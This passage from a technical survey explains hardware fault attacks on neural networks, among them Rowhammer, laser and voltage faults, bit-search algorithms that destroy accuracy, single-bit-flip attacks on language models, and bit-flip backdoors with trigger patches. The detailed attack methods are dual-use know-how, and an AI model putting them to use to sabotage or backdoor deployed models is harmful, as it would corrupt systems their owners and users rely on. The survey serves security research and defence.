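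The network had 620 parameters and read handwritten digits with 92% accuracy. Setting the leading bit of five weights, 0.1% of the network's 4,960 bits, cut its accuracy to 39%. Ten faults cut it to 25%, and further faults did not lower it. The measurements followed the simulation closely, so anyone with a copy of the model and a map of the chip's memory can plan most of the attack in software. The team assumed the attacker had both because it was evaluating security in the worst case. A network this small has little redundancy, so it is hard to say how many faults a larger one on the same chip would need.

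*DeepLaser* (Breier, Hou and colleagues, 2018) attacked instructions instead of weights. A single laser pulse made the 8-bit chip on an Arduino Uno hobby board skip one instruction while it computed a layer's activation function. Skipping a jump forced the output of ReLU to 0. In sigmoid and tanh, the skip removed a minus sign, so sigmoid returned 1 − y instead of y and tanh returned −y. Softmax produced either no output or invalid values.

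A skipped instruction can make a proven property fail without changing any weight. If the second hidden unit of the small network returns 0, both outputs are 0 across the whole square, and class 1 no longer scores higher than class 2. Larger networks seem less fragile. *DeepLaser* simulated random faults in the last hidden layer of digit classifiers and found that, to succeed more than half the time, an attacker had to fault at least half the units when they used sigmoid or tanh, and at least three-quarters when they used ReLU. ReLU units often return 0 anyway, which may explain the difference. The paper gives no accuracy figures from the chip.

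### Voltage faults from a neighbour on the same chip

An attacker can sometimes cause a voltage dip remotely. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture, and cloud companies offer FPGAs for running neural networks. Researchers have proposed letting several customers share one FPGA. The customers' circuits draw power through the same wiring, so a circuit that suddenly draws a large current lowers the voltage for its neighbours. According to the survey *Multi-Tenant Cloud FPGA* (2022), only clock and voltage faults are possible on a shared FPGA, because lasers and similar tools need physical access to the hardware.

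*DeepStrike* (Luo, Gongye and colleagues, 2021) tested this on a PYNQ-Z1 development board running LeNet-5, a small digit classifier with 96.17% accuracy. The attacking circuit had no information about the network's weights, inputs or outputs. It used small fluctuations in the shared supply voltage to identify which layer was running, then caused voltage dips of 10 nanoseconds each. The second convolutional layer was the most sensitive, and 4,500 dips during that layer lowered accuracy by 14%, the largest drop in the experiment. The same number of dips at random moments lowered accuracy much less.

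These dips disturbed multiplications in progress, so the errors were temporary. Thousands of them did far less damage than Dumont and colleagues' five chosen bits, although the networks and chips differ too much for an exact comparison. *Deep-Dup* (2020) describes a related attack in which a neighbour's circuit draws enough power to make the accelerator use duplicated weights. The DeepStrike board was a prototype of a shared cloud FPGA, so the experiment shows that the attack is physically possible but not that a commercial service is vulnerable.

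### Electromagnetic pulses in 2026

*The Weight of a Bit* compared number formats using electromagnetic pulses, which were imprecise. Breier and colleagues loaded weights into a 4 MB SRAM chip, fired one pulse, read the memory back and ran the damaged network on a separate GPU. A pulse changed 6 to 7.5% of the bits, or at least two million, and affected the same addresses day after day. About 1.3% of the 32-bit floating-point weights turned into "not a number", and floating-point networks lost almost all their accuracy. For the 8-bit version of VGG-11, the paper reports about 70% accuracy after the fault, slightly above the 68.2% it gives for the undamaged network, so this network probably lost little accuracy.

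The paper's explanation for the 8-bit result is doubtful. Many of the corrupted bytes had become 11111111 or 11111110, and the paper describes 11111111 as the largest value a weight can take. In two's complement, these bytes represent −1 and −2. The pulses were therefore setting many weights close to zero, which networks generally tolerate better than large errors. Pulses that produced a different bit pattern might have hurt the 8-bit networks more.

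*Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (Kučerák, Breier and Hou, 2026), by members of the same group, reports tests on a complete commercial accelerator. The team fired single pulses at the USB device while it ran three image classifiers with clean accuracies of 71 to 78%. At a sensitive spot on the chip, 18 to 31% of pulses cut accuracy to below 5%. Accuracy stayed that low until the team reloaded the model, and the device reported no error. Another 12 to 40% of pulses made the device fail, usually in a way that any monitoring program would detect.

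Pulses fired after the model was loaded but before inference began, while the device was idle, caused such collapses about as often. Checking the weights at loading time therefore isn't enough. But the team could not tell whether a pulse had changed weights, instructions or settings such as scaling factors, because the device has no way to read out its internal state. The results also come from a single unit, and there was no matching series of runs without pulses.

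The network collapsed at a repeatable rate, but the form of the collapse varied. In 12 of the 22 collapses that the team recorded in full, the network gave the same class for every input, and that class varied from one pulse to the next under identical settings. In the other 10, the predictions were concentrated in fewer classes.

Hommes and colleagues obtained much finer control on a Cortex-M4 microcontroller. They first worked out which faults would leave a register in a predictable state, then trained a network to misclassify whenever that state appeared. The temporary fault triggers this backdoor, and the attacker chooses which wrong answer the network gives, but must have tampered with the model beforehand. They count none of the 17 earlier physical attacks on neural networks in their table as targeted in this sense.

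### How these methods compare with Rowhammer

| Method | Access needed | What a fault typically changes | Repeatability | Plausible targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser | the device in hand, with the package open | one or two bits, or one instruction | very high once the attacker has mapped the chip | embedded devices |
| Voltage dip | the device's power supply, or a circuit on the same FPGA | values in transit, instructions | depends on timing | embedded devices, shared FPGAs |
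| Clock disturbance | usually the device's clock | values in transit, instructions | depends on timing | embedded devices, FPGAs |
| Electromagnetic pulse | a coil very close to the chip | anything from one register to millions of stored bits | stable rates, but the exact effect can vary | embedded devices |
| Rowhammer | a program on the same machine | stored bits in a few weak DRAM cells | the same cells tend to flip again | shared servers and GPUs |

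Only a laser lets the attacker choose almost any bit, but it is the least practical method outside a laboratory, and if the fault in flash is transient, the attacker must fire the laser again at every inference. Rowhammer gives less choice of bits, but the attacker can work remotely and the altered weight stays altered. Rowhammer is therefore the more plausible threat to a large model on a rented GPU. For a camera on a street pole, an attack with an electromagnetic coil or through the power supply is more plausible. Since someone who can reach the camera could also break it, a physical attack makes most sense when the attacker wants wrong answers that nobody notices.

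### Particle strikes and chips that compute wrongly

Hardware errors also occur without an attacker. Neutrons and other particles, many produced by cosmic rays, can deposit enough charge in a chip to flip a bit. Engineers call this a soft error because the circuit is undamaged. The other main cause is a defective chip, which may pass its factory tests and then produce wrong results for certain data or at certain temperatures. If no error message follows, the result is silent data corruption.

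The available error rates for memory are old. Herault, a researcher at the French institute Inria, cites a 2009 study of Google's data centres in which 8% of memory modules had at least one error each year. This figure includes DRAM errors from any cause, even those that ECC corrected. He also cites a 2016 study that recorded thousands of DRAM faults on a supercomputer with ECC switched off. Many were simultaneous double flips, which ECC cannot correct when both flips are in the same word.

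Newer studies mostly concern faults in logic, the circuits that do the arithmetic. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* notes that ECC protects SRAM and parity checks protect network links, but some hardware blocks have no such protection. It also notes that ageing or latent defects can cause initially healthy machines to start producing silent errors during a long training job.

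The most quoted figure for silent data corruption comes from Meta, and most readers see it second-hand. ZenML's *LLMOps database* gives it as about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for soft errors from cosmic rays. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) gives it as one affected machine in a thousand and adds that a large training run can expect an event every one to two weeks. Neither source gives a time period for the one-in-a-thousand figure, so it is better read as the share of hardware affected than as a rate.

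*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* reports that its detection system found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of production training, or one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, the 16,384 GPUs Meta used to train Llama 3 would have an incident about every five days, somewhat more often than Meta's estimate. A model running on eight GPUs would have one every 28 years. The risk probably varies between GPUs, since the system found only 13 faulty ones.

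These counts include only detected cases. In *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), Meta reports that its own screening of AMD GPUs caught more than twice as much silent corruption as the manufacturer's tool. The errors are often more complex than a single flipped bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a GPU's logic gates for over three million simulator hours. Single-bit flips made up a minority of the resulting bit-flip errors, and other faults turned values into zero, infinity or "not a number".

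The GPU studies covered training, when a wrong result can alter the weights. Those altered weights are saved in the file that a verifier examines. But during inference, a defective chip can give a wrong answer even when the weights match the verified file exactly.

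## How an attacker finds the few bits that destroy accuracy

An attacker who can flip only a handful of bits does far more harm by choosing them than by flipping bits at random, as cosmic rays do. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, flipped 100 random bits in an image classifier with 8-bit weights, which lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. When they chose the bits, 13 flips cut the same network's accuracy to the level of random guessing.

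### Why most flips do little

The small network from the earlier sections stores its eight weights in 32 bits. At the input (1, 1), only two of the 32 possible single-bit flips change its prediction. Sixteen of the bits belong to weights into or out of the first hidden unit, which outputs 0 at this input and still does after any single flip. Another eight belong to weights into the second hidden unit. Flipping one of those changes the second output but leaves it negative, so the network still predicts class 1. Of the remaining eight bits, only the two sign bits change the prediction when flipped.

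Large networks tolerate random flips for similar reasons. Many units are inactive on a given input, each weight adds little to its sum, and errors in different weights partly cancel. In *DeepHammer*, Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) found that a single flip in an 8-bit network caused no observable loss of accuracy 99% of the time. Random flips can still do harm in large numbers. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports that flipping 3 bits in every 10,000 ruined a small 8-bit language model in 26 of 500 trials.

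The attacker finds the exceptions with the same tool that trains the network. The loss, L, is a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. Training computes the derivative of L with respect to each weight w and moves the weight in the direction that lowers L. An attacker uses the derivative to find changes that raise L. If a flip changes w by Δw, the first-order estimate of the damage is

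ΔL ≈ (∂L/∂w) × Δw

The estimated change in loss from several flips is the sum of the estimates for each flip. Random flips mostly land on weights with small derivatives, and many of them lower the loss. A well-chosen flip hits a weight with a large derivative and changes it by a large amount in the direction that raises the loss.

### Progressive bit search

The attacker wants the highest loss from a fixed number of flips, but there are too many possible sets of flips to test them all. ResNet-18, the classifier whose accuracy 13 flips destroyed, has 93.5 million weight bits and so about 10^94 different sets of 13. Rakin and colleagues instead choose one bit at a time, a method they call progressive bit search.

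They first turn the derivative for a weight into a derivative for each of its bits. With step size s, bit j of a quantized weight counts for 2^j steps, so

∂L/∂b_j = s × 2^j × ∂L/∂w

The sign bit of a Q-bit weight counts for −2^(Q−1) steps, so its derivative is −s × 2^(Q−1) × ∂L/∂w. A 0 can only become a 1, and this raises the estimated loss only if the bit's derivative is positive. A 1 can only become a 0, so there the derivative must be negative. The search then runs as follows:

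1. Feed the network a batch of images (256 for ImageNet) and compute the derivative for every bit.
2. In each layer, take the bit with the largest derivative, flip it if that raises the estimated loss, measure the actual loss and restore the bit.
3. Compare the layers and permanently flip the candidate that gave the highest measured loss.
4. Start again from the altered network, until its accuracy is no better than chance.

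The attacker needs the weights and some images but not their correct labels, because the search uses the undamaged network's outputs as labels.

The small network shows why the search measures the loss as well as estimating it. The usual loss for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability that softmax assigns to the right class. If class 1 is the right class, this loss is 0.624 at (1, 1).

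| Layer | Best candidates | Change in the weight | Estimated rise in loss | Measured rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | sign bit of either weight into hidden 2 | 0.3 to −0.5, or 0.7 to −0.1 | 0.053 | 0.055 |
| Output | sign bit of either weight out of hidden 2 | 0 to −8/7, or −1/7 to 1 | 0.531 | 0.689 |

The estimate is almost exact in the hidden layer and about a quarter too low in the output layer, but it still ranks the layers correctly. The search picks one of the two tied flips that change the prediction.

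Progressive bit search can also miss an attack. Both weights into the first hidden unit have a derivative of zero, because that unit's ReLU is off. Flipping the sign bit of either weight alone raises the unit's sum from −1 to −0.2, which leaves the unit off. Flipping both raises the sum to 0.6, which switches the unit on, and the network then predicts class 2. The search would never try this pair, because it scores each of the two bits at zero. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that a network is safe.

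Rakin and colleagues ran the search five times on each 8-bit ImageNet network and counted the flips needed to push accuracy below 0.2%, where random guessing gives 0.1%. ResNet-18, which started at 69.5%, needed a median of 13 flips. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 needed 11 each, and AlexNet needed 17 out of its 489 million bits. The researchers made all of these flips in software.

The position of a flip also matters, since later layers can amplify an error in an early one. In a VGG16 network that sorts small images into ten classes, 20 flips in the first layer cut accuracy to 10%, while 20 flips in the last layer left it at about 85%. But in the ResNets, whose shortcut connections carry values past some layers, the search spread its flips fairly evenly across layers.

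### Floating-point networks hardly need a search

In the same year, Hong and colleagues published *Terminal Brain Damage*, a study of single bit flips in 19 image classifiers that store their weights in 32-bit floating point. They called a parameter vulnerable if flipping one of its bits made the network lose more than a tenth of its accuracy. In 18 of the networks, between 41% and 51% of the parameters were vulnerable. Every network also had at least one parameter where a single flip removed over 90% of the accuracy.

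The team compared flip directions in five networks, and only flips from 0 to 1 did this much damage. The main cause is the leading exponent bit, which makes a weight enormous when it flips to 1. About half the parameters are not vulnerable because they are negative, and an enormous negative weight usually gives a negative sum, which ReLU turns into 0. When the team replaced ReLU with a variant that lets negative values through, 99% of the parameters became vulnerable. Doubling the layers' width did not change the proportion of vulnerable parameters.

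The figures for the largest networks are estimates. Testing every bit of the ImageNet version of VGG16 would have taken about 942 days, so the team sampled 20,000 parameters at a time and flipped only the leading exponent bit. They found 42% of VGG16's parameters vulnerable. Since each parameter has 32 bits, a random flip in VGG16 does serious damage at least 1.3% of the time. If flips act independently, there is about a 73% chance that at least one of 100 random flips will do such damage. Floating-point networks therefore fail under random faults that would barely affect an 8-bit network.

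The Rowhammer part of the study was a simulation and did not involve hammering the memory of a running network. It used a database of real flips that other researchers had recorded on 12 memory setups to determine which flips an attacker could use against a network stored in that memory. An attacker who could place the weights precisely needed a median of 64 hammering attempts to find a usable cell.

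### DeepHammer: real flips in quantized networks

A year later, Yao and colleagues used Rowhammer on ordinary computer memory to flip chosen bits in networks with 8-bit weights. They tested 12 network designs on four datasets of images and speech. Between 2 and 24 flips were enough to reduce a network's accuracy to the level of random guessing, and the attack took minutes. The attacker knew the weights and could run an ordinary program on the victim's machine.

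The main difficulty was that an attacker can seldom flip the bits that a search selects. An operating system allocates memory in pages, typically of 4,096 bytes. The attacker can get a whole page of weights placed on weak memory but cannot move the weights within the page. A weak cell is therefore useful only if the target bit is at the same position in its page and needs to flip in the direction that cell flips.

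A page has 32,768 bits, and the database behind Hong and colleagues' simulation lists between 1,365 and 21,538 cells per setup that flip from 0 to 1. If each of those cells is equally likely to be at any position in a page, the chance that at least one matches the position of a given target bit is roughly 4% on the setup with the fewest cells and 48% on the setup with the most. The chance of finding matches for all of ten given targets is less than one in a thousand, even on the most vulnerable setup.

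Yao and colleagues therefore recorded the memory's weak cells first. They then ran a gradient search like the one above, but only over bits that matched the record, and gave preference to bits with several suitable cells. Flipping two bits in the same page required a page of memory with weak cells in both places. The restriction was workable because the search could often find several different damaging sets of bits for the same network.

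The attacker also had to flip exactly the chosen bits. Extra flips reduced the damage, which surprised the team. The search picks each bit for its combined effect with the earlier ones, so an unplanned flip can apparently offset part of that effect.

DeepHammer shows that a running model can differ from the stored one. The attacker could only read the weight file, and the flips generally disappeared when the machine restarted, so anyone who retested the file would have found an undamaged network.

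### Searching without the victim's data

Progressive bit search needs images like the ones the network was trained on, which an owner might keep secret. *ZeBRA* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2021) showed that this secrecy offers little protection, because many networks contain a summary of their training data. A batch-normalization layer stores the mean and standard deviation of the values that pass through it, estimated during training, and uses them to rescale those values.

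ZeBRA starts from random noise and adjusts it until two conditions roughly hold. The network must assign the noise to a chosen class, and the values inside the network must have the stored means and standard deviations. In symbols, it lowers

λ₁ × (classification loss) + λ₂ × Σ (‖μ′ − μ‖² + ‖σ′ − σ‖²)

where μ and σ are the stored statistics of a layer, μ′ and σ′ are those that the artificial images produce, and the sum runs over the layers. The images look nothing like photographs, but their gradients identify damaging bits. Unadjusted noise failed in every trial.

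The team ran both methods 50 times in software on 8-bit ImageNet networks. The table gives the fewest and most flips needed to bring accuracy below 0.2%, with the mean in brackets.

| Network | Search with real images | ZeBRA |
|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 9–35 (16.5) | 6–10 (8.5) |
| Inception-v3 | 2–6 (3.2) | 2–4 (2.5) |
| ResNet-18 | 5–15 (8.1) | 6–9 (7.2) |
| ResNet-34 | 4–17 (9.5) | 5–6 (5.1) |
| ResNet-50 | 2–30 (8.4) | 4–6 (4.7) |
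| MobileNetV2 | 1–8 (2.7) | 1–2 (1.7) |

The column for real images shows that the same search that produced the well-known 13-flip result destroyed ResNet-18's accuracy with only 5 flips when it had a luckier batch of images. Published flip counts are therefore upper limits on what an attacker needs, and a better search can lower them. Park and colleagues write that their method is guaranteed to reach the minimum, but that can't be right, since its best result on ResNet-18 was 6 flips.

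In MobileNetV2, a compact design for phones, flipping one bit was sometimes enough to destroy accuracy. The network filters each channel separately and then mixes all the channels together, so one huge value in one channel spreads to every channel after it.

For these results, the search still used real images to check when accuracy had collapsed. When the check used artificial images too, the search sometimes stopped too early, but the attack still cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.5% to an average of 8.4%. The attacker therefore needs the model's weights but not real data, and the weights of many models are public.

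### One flip in a language model

Large language models have a hundred or more times as many parameters as these classifiers, and for a while their size seemed to protect them. In one earlier test, a model with 1.8 billion parameters still had 94% accuracy after 500 sign-bit flips. But a single flip can be enough. The 2025 paper on brain damage without data, described in the first section, reduced language models to 0% accuracy by flipping one exponent bit. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) then showed that a single flip can destroy accuracy even when it leaves the weight at an ordinary size.

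Their score for a weight is the first-order estimate with its sign removed:

score = |∂L/∂w| × max |Δw|

The maximum covers only flips that keep the weight between the smallest and largest values in its layer. Suppose a layer's weights run from −1 to 1 and one of them is 0.5. Flipping its leading exponent bit in 16-bit floating point would give 32,768, which is outside that range. Flipping its sign bit gives −0.5, the largest change possible within the range. A defence that checks for abnormally large weights would miss this flip.

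The rule also makes the search fast. No permitted change can exceed the width of the layer's range, so a weight's score can't exceed its derivative times that width. Once this limit falls below the hundredth-best score so far, the search can skip every weight in the layer with a smaller derivative. In a model with 14.8 billion parameters, the search had to score only 15,569 of them. It then tested the 100 best candidates one by one. The whole process took about 18 minutes on one data-centre GPU.

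The team tested seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam, and SST-2, a task of classifying sentences as positive or negative. In BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format with eight exponent bits, flipping a single bit reduced every model's accuracy to 0% on both tests. In the two models the team checked further, flipping bits chosen using MMLU also cut accuracy to 0% on school mathematics problems and to 32% and 41% on an easy science test.

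A model guessing among four options would score about 25%, so a score of zero with exact matching of answers suggests that the models had stopped producing valid answers. The changed weight may be hard to spot, but anyone who reads the output would probably notice the damage. *TFL* (2026) lists newer attacks that keep the text fluent, a different goal that needs a different search.

Guo and colleagues edited the bits in software, scored each candidate on only 100 questions and reported the best of three runs. A fall from around 70% to zero is still too large to be due to luck, but the result doesn't show whether an attacker could cause the same flip in hardware. That is much easier when one flip is enough, especially if any of several bits will do. The search found 52 bits in Llama 3.1 8B that could each bring its MMLU score below chance when flipped alone. If an attacker could use any one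 of 50 bits, all flipping from 0 to 1, the calculation for DeepHammer gives about two suitable memory cells on the setup with the fewest and about 33 on the setup with the most.

One paper, *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025), claims that flipping single bits with Rowhammer cut the accuracy of a 4-bit language model with 1.5 billion parameters from 73.5% to 0%. It also reports flips that made a model produce harmful answers. The evidence that Rowhammer caused these flips is thin. The paper doesn't identify the memory chips, and it gives an access rate of at most about 480 per second. That is fewer than 50 accesses in a tenth of a second, whereas Rowhammer on DDR4 memory takes about 10,000 activations between two refreshes. Either the figure counts something else or Rowhammer did not cause the flips. The paper also reports complete success at flipping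 chosen bits, without explaining how weak cells came to be in the right places. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is safer to treat single-flip failures of language models as shown only in software. GPUHammer did ruin networks with real flips on a GPU, but those were image classifiers.

### Carrying a flip over to another model

Developers often build a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, by attaching an image encoder to an existing language model and training the combination further. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, tested whether bit flips that damage a language model also damage the vision-language models built on it. They searched three public language models for damaging bits, then flipped the bits at the same positions in nine vision-language models derived from them, without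 searching again.

They compared five search methods and tested the top 64 bits from each, one at a time. They converted the affected block of weights to 8-bit integers before each flip and back to BF16 afterwards. For three of the methods, the table counts the bits that each destroyed at least half of a model's accuracy. Ranges in the table cover the vision-language models built on the same language model. The other two methods found at most four such bits in any model.

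| Model tested | AttentionBreaker | Progressive bit search | A search without real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| vision-language models built on it | 64 | 2 | 9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| vision-language models built on it | 0 | 5–6 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 62 | 44 | 12 |
| vision-language models built on it | 62–63 | 33–46 | 9–12 |

Damaging bits carried over to the derived model even though further training had changed the weights around them. Hong and colleagues had also found, in image classifiers, that when a developer reused layers from a public network without retraining them, every vulnerable parameter in those layers stayed vulnerable. An attacker can therefore use a public model to find which bits to flip in a private model derived from it.

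The scoring may account for much of why the vision-language models appear far more fragile than the language model itself in the Llama rows. The language models took multiple-choice tests, and the figures suggest that the scoring compared only the four answer letters, so a broken model would still get about 25%. The image questions were open-ended and had no such floor. Llama-2-7B started at 47.1%, so falling to 25% is a relative loss of 47%, just short of the table's threshold. Mistral-7B started at 64.1%, so the same drop to 25% is a loss of 61%. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, supports this reading, since 61 of the 64 AttentionBreaker bits in Llama-2-7B raised it from about 8 to over 1,000.

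Bit flips can also change a model's behaviour without reducing its accuracy much. At least 14 of the bits that progressive bit search chose in Llama-2-7B made the model give the same answer to more than half the questions, while its accuracy fell by less than a tenth. An owner who monitored only a test score would probably not have noticed the change.

The results depended greatly on the search method. A defender who tested Gemma-2-2B with AttentionBreaker alone would have concluded that no single flip could hurt it, but progressive bit search found three that did. The study examined the logical effect of the flips but not how to cause them physically.

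### Does quantization protect a network?

Quantization protects against random faults, such as those caused by cosmic rays and ageing chips, because it limits how far one flip can move a weight. Hong and colleagues found that it cut the share of vulnerable parameters in their digit classifiers from about 50% to between 1 and 2%.

The gain is much smaller against an attacker who chooses which bits to flip, because a network with a hundred million weights still has a million vulnerable ones if 1% are vulnerable. Storing each weight in fewer bits doesn't consistently help either. Rakin and colleagues attacked four ResNets at 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight. The median number of flips needed went from 10 to 11 to 7 in the smallest network and from 18 to 17 to 21 in the largest.

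Guo and colleagues counted the bits in each language model that could push its MMLU score below chance if flipped alone. They tried only the 100 best candidates, so the true counts may be higher.

| Model | BF16 | 8-bit, integer weights only | 8-bit, all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53 | 2 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 15 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38 | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 2 | 2 |
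| Gemma3-12B | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 2 | 4 |

The integer weights have far fewer fatal bits. But the software that quantized these models leaves some small groups of parameters, such as biases and normalization factors, in floating point because they take up little memory. If the attacker can flip bits in these too, three of the seven models have at least as many known fatal bits as they had in BF16. The last column is the realistic case because a deployed model holds all its parameters in memory.

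The limit on each flip can also be loose, because it depends on the largest weight in the layer. If that weight is 50 times the typical one, a flip can make a typical weight about 50 times too large without taking it outside the layer's normal range.

Having fewer fatal bits makes a hardware attack harder, because the attacker needs one of them to sit in a weak memory cell. With two targets instead of fifty, many machines would have no suitable cell. But several flips together can destroy accuracy even when no single flip does. Gemma3-12B had no fatal single bit among its integer weights, yet five flips there cut its MMLU score from 64% to 4%.

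## Flips that implant a backdoor or change chosen outputs

When a network's accuracy collapses, anyone who reads its output can see that something is wrong. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed has to change a few answers and leave the rest alone. Published attacks of this kind have three different aims:

- Send chosen inputs to a chosen class. The inputs can be one photograph or every photograph of a hen, and the attacker does not alter them.
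- Implant a backdoor. Any input that carries a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, then goes to the attacker's class.
- Make a language model give a false answer to selected prompts.

With the first and third aims, the attacker only has to wait for the chosen input after flipping the bits. A backdoor takes more effort because someone must add the trigger to the input, but it also works on inputs the attacker has never seen.

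### The attacker's objective

Bai, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack Against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits*, wrote the first aim as an optimization problem, and with small changes it fits the other two. Let b be the original bits of the weights and b′ the bits after the attack. The attacker looks for the b′ with the lowest value of

L_attack(b′) + λ × L_keep(b′), subject to d(b, b′) ≤ k

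L_attack is low when the network gives the outputs the attacker wants. L_keep is the ordinary loss on a sample of other inputs, so it is low when the network still handles those correctly. λ sets the balance between the two. The distance d counts the bits that differ, and k limits the number of flips, since each one takes time and hammering may attract attention. The searches in the previous section had no L_keep because they were meant to damage every answer.

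### Sending chosen inputs to another class

Bai and colleagues targeted one image at a time. They changed only the last-layer weights that feed the scores of the image's true class and the target class. L_attack reaches zero when the target class's score is above m by a fixed margin and the true class's score is below m by the same margin, where m is the highest score the intact network gives to any class other than the true one.

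ResNet-18's last layer has 512 inputs, so at 8 bits per weight the two scores depend on 8,192 bits. Each bit is either flipped or not, which makes the problem hard to solve exactly. The team therefore let every bit take fractional values under two conditions. All n values must lie between 0 and 1, which confines the point they define to a cube, and that point must be √n/2 from the cube's centre, where every value is ½. Only the cube's corners are that far from the centre, and every value there is exactly 0 or 1. A method for continuous problems can then work towards a valid set of flips.

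On an 8-bit ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the attack needed 7.37 flips on average. It made the network assign the chosen image to the chosen class every time and lowered accuracy on other images by 0.09%. The team assumed that the attacker could flip any bit precisely.

*T-BFA* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2020) targets whole classes. One version of the attack sends every input to a single class. Another sends inputs from one class to another without regard for the remaining classes, and a stealthy version also tries to keep those classes correct. The stealthy version minimizes L_attack + L_keep, which amounts to setting λ to 1. All three use a form of progressive bit search, the method from the previous section that adds one flip at a time.

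In the team's main example, flipping 27 of the 88 million weight bits in a ResNet-18 made it label every hen in ImageNet as a goose. Accuracy on the other classes fell to 59.35%, about ten percentage points below normal for this network, which is a large enough drop for an owner to notice. Bai and colleagues reduced accuracy far less, but they changed the answer for only one image, which is much easier than changing it for a whole class.

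### A backdoor in the small network

The small network from the earlier sections can contain a backdoor that does not hurt its performance on normal inputs. The weight from the first input to the first hidden unit has the bits 1001, or −0.7. Flipping its sign bit gives 0001, or 0.1. Suppose the trigger is setting the second input to 0.

| Input | Outputs of the intact network | Outputs after the flip |
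|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), no trigger | (0, −0.143), class 1 | (0, −0.143), class 1 |
| (1, 0), with the trigger | (0, −0.043), class 1 | (−0.1, 0.043), class 2 |

At (1, 1), the first hidden unit's sum is now 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, so ReLU still returns 0 and the outputs don't change. With the trigger, the sum is 0.1, so the unit activates and the prediction changes to class 2. The same happens for any positive first input.

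The proof in the first section covered all inputs between 0.9 and 1.1, and the inputs that trigger the backdoor are not among them. For the inputs it covered, the altered sum never rises above −0.16, so the unit stays off and the proved property still holds for the altered network.

### Fitting a trigger and a set of flips to each other

In a larger network, the attacker has to find both the trigger and the flips. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *TBT*, introduced the first method for doing this to a deployed network, and called it Targeted Bit Trojan. The attacker needs the weights and a small batch of test images but no training data. The steps are:

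1. Rank the units that feed the last layer by how strongly the loss depends on their weights into the target class, and keep the top few.
2. Hold all the weights fixed and adjust the pixels of a small patch until those units give a large output, about 10.
3. Hold the patch fixed and retrain only the selected last-layer weights. The loss is the sum of the ordinary loss on clean images and the loss on images with the patch, which now carry the target class as their label.
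4. Compare the new 8-bit weights with the old ones. The bits that differ are the ones to flip.

The loss in step 3 is again the general objective with λ = 1. The attacker limits how many weights may change, which limits the number of flips only indirectly. The method optimizes the trigger and the flips one after the other, but they work together because the retraining uses units that the patch already excites.

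The team tested the attack on a ResNet-18 with 91.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Flipping 84 bits, the paper's headline result, sent 91.93% of images with the trigger to the target class but cut accuracy on clean images to 82.28%. Flipping 413 bits, about five times as many, sent 93.23% of images with the trigger to the target class and kept accuracy on clean images at 89.09%.

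With the patch in the bottom right corner, the attack's success rate ranged from 81% to 99% across the ten target classes. Moving the patch to the top left raised the rate for the hardest class from 81% to 96%.

### Testing the attack against real memory

Targeted Bit Trojan flips bits only in the last layer. In a small network, that layer fits into one 4,096-byte page of memory, so the attack requires a single page with weak cells in all the right places. In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) tested whether such pages exist.

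The team hammered 128 megabytes of DDR3 memory and found 381,962 cells that flipped, or 0.036% of the total. With 32,768 pages to choose from, an attacker can almost always find one with a weak cell at a given position. The team put the chance of finding a page that matches two given positions at 3%, and three positions at 0.003%. These figures assume 34 weak cells per page, but the total count gives an average of about 12, which lowers the chance for two positions to roughly 0.4%. In either case, an attacker can rely on only one chosen flip per page.

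Tol and colleagues built this limit into their method. They divide the weights into as many groups as there are flips, with each group filling at least one page, and change one weight per group. They alternate between adjusting the trigger and adjusting the weights, using the same loss for both, so here the two are optimized together. At intervals, they reduce each weight's change to one bit by keeping only the highest bit that differs. For example, if training has moved a weight from 1101 (−3) to 1010 (−6), the last three bits differ, and flipping only the highest of them gives 1001 (−7).

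The table compares the two methods in this team's tests. In each pair of percentages, the first is attack success and the second is accuracy on clean images. The last two columns count only flips for which the team found a matching weak cell.

| Network and intact accuracy | Method | Flips planned | Result if all flips work | Flips available | Result in real memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, 91.78% | Targeted Bit Trojan | 44 | 95.43%, 86.61% | 1 | 4.71%, 91.72% |
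| | joint method | 10 | 94.62%, 91.24% | 10 | 92.67%, 89.04% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 93.10% | Targeted Bit Trojan | 95 | 88.82%, 82.87% | 1 | 48.12%, 92.60% |
| | joint method | 99 | 95.26%, 92.95% | 99 | 93.30%, 90.71% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, 76.13% | Targeted Bit Trojan | 543 | 99.98%, 75.60% | 1 | 0.10%, 73.78% |
| | joint method | 1,475 | 98.22%, 70.64% | 1,475 | 96.20%, 68.94% |

Targeted Bit Trojan mostly failed because only one of the bit flips it needed was possible in memory. The joint method's success rate barely fell, but its accuracy dropped by about two more points, probably because hammering also flipped some bits by accident. The paper's introduction reports over 91% accuracy and 94% success for ResNet-20, but those figures exclude the accidental flips.

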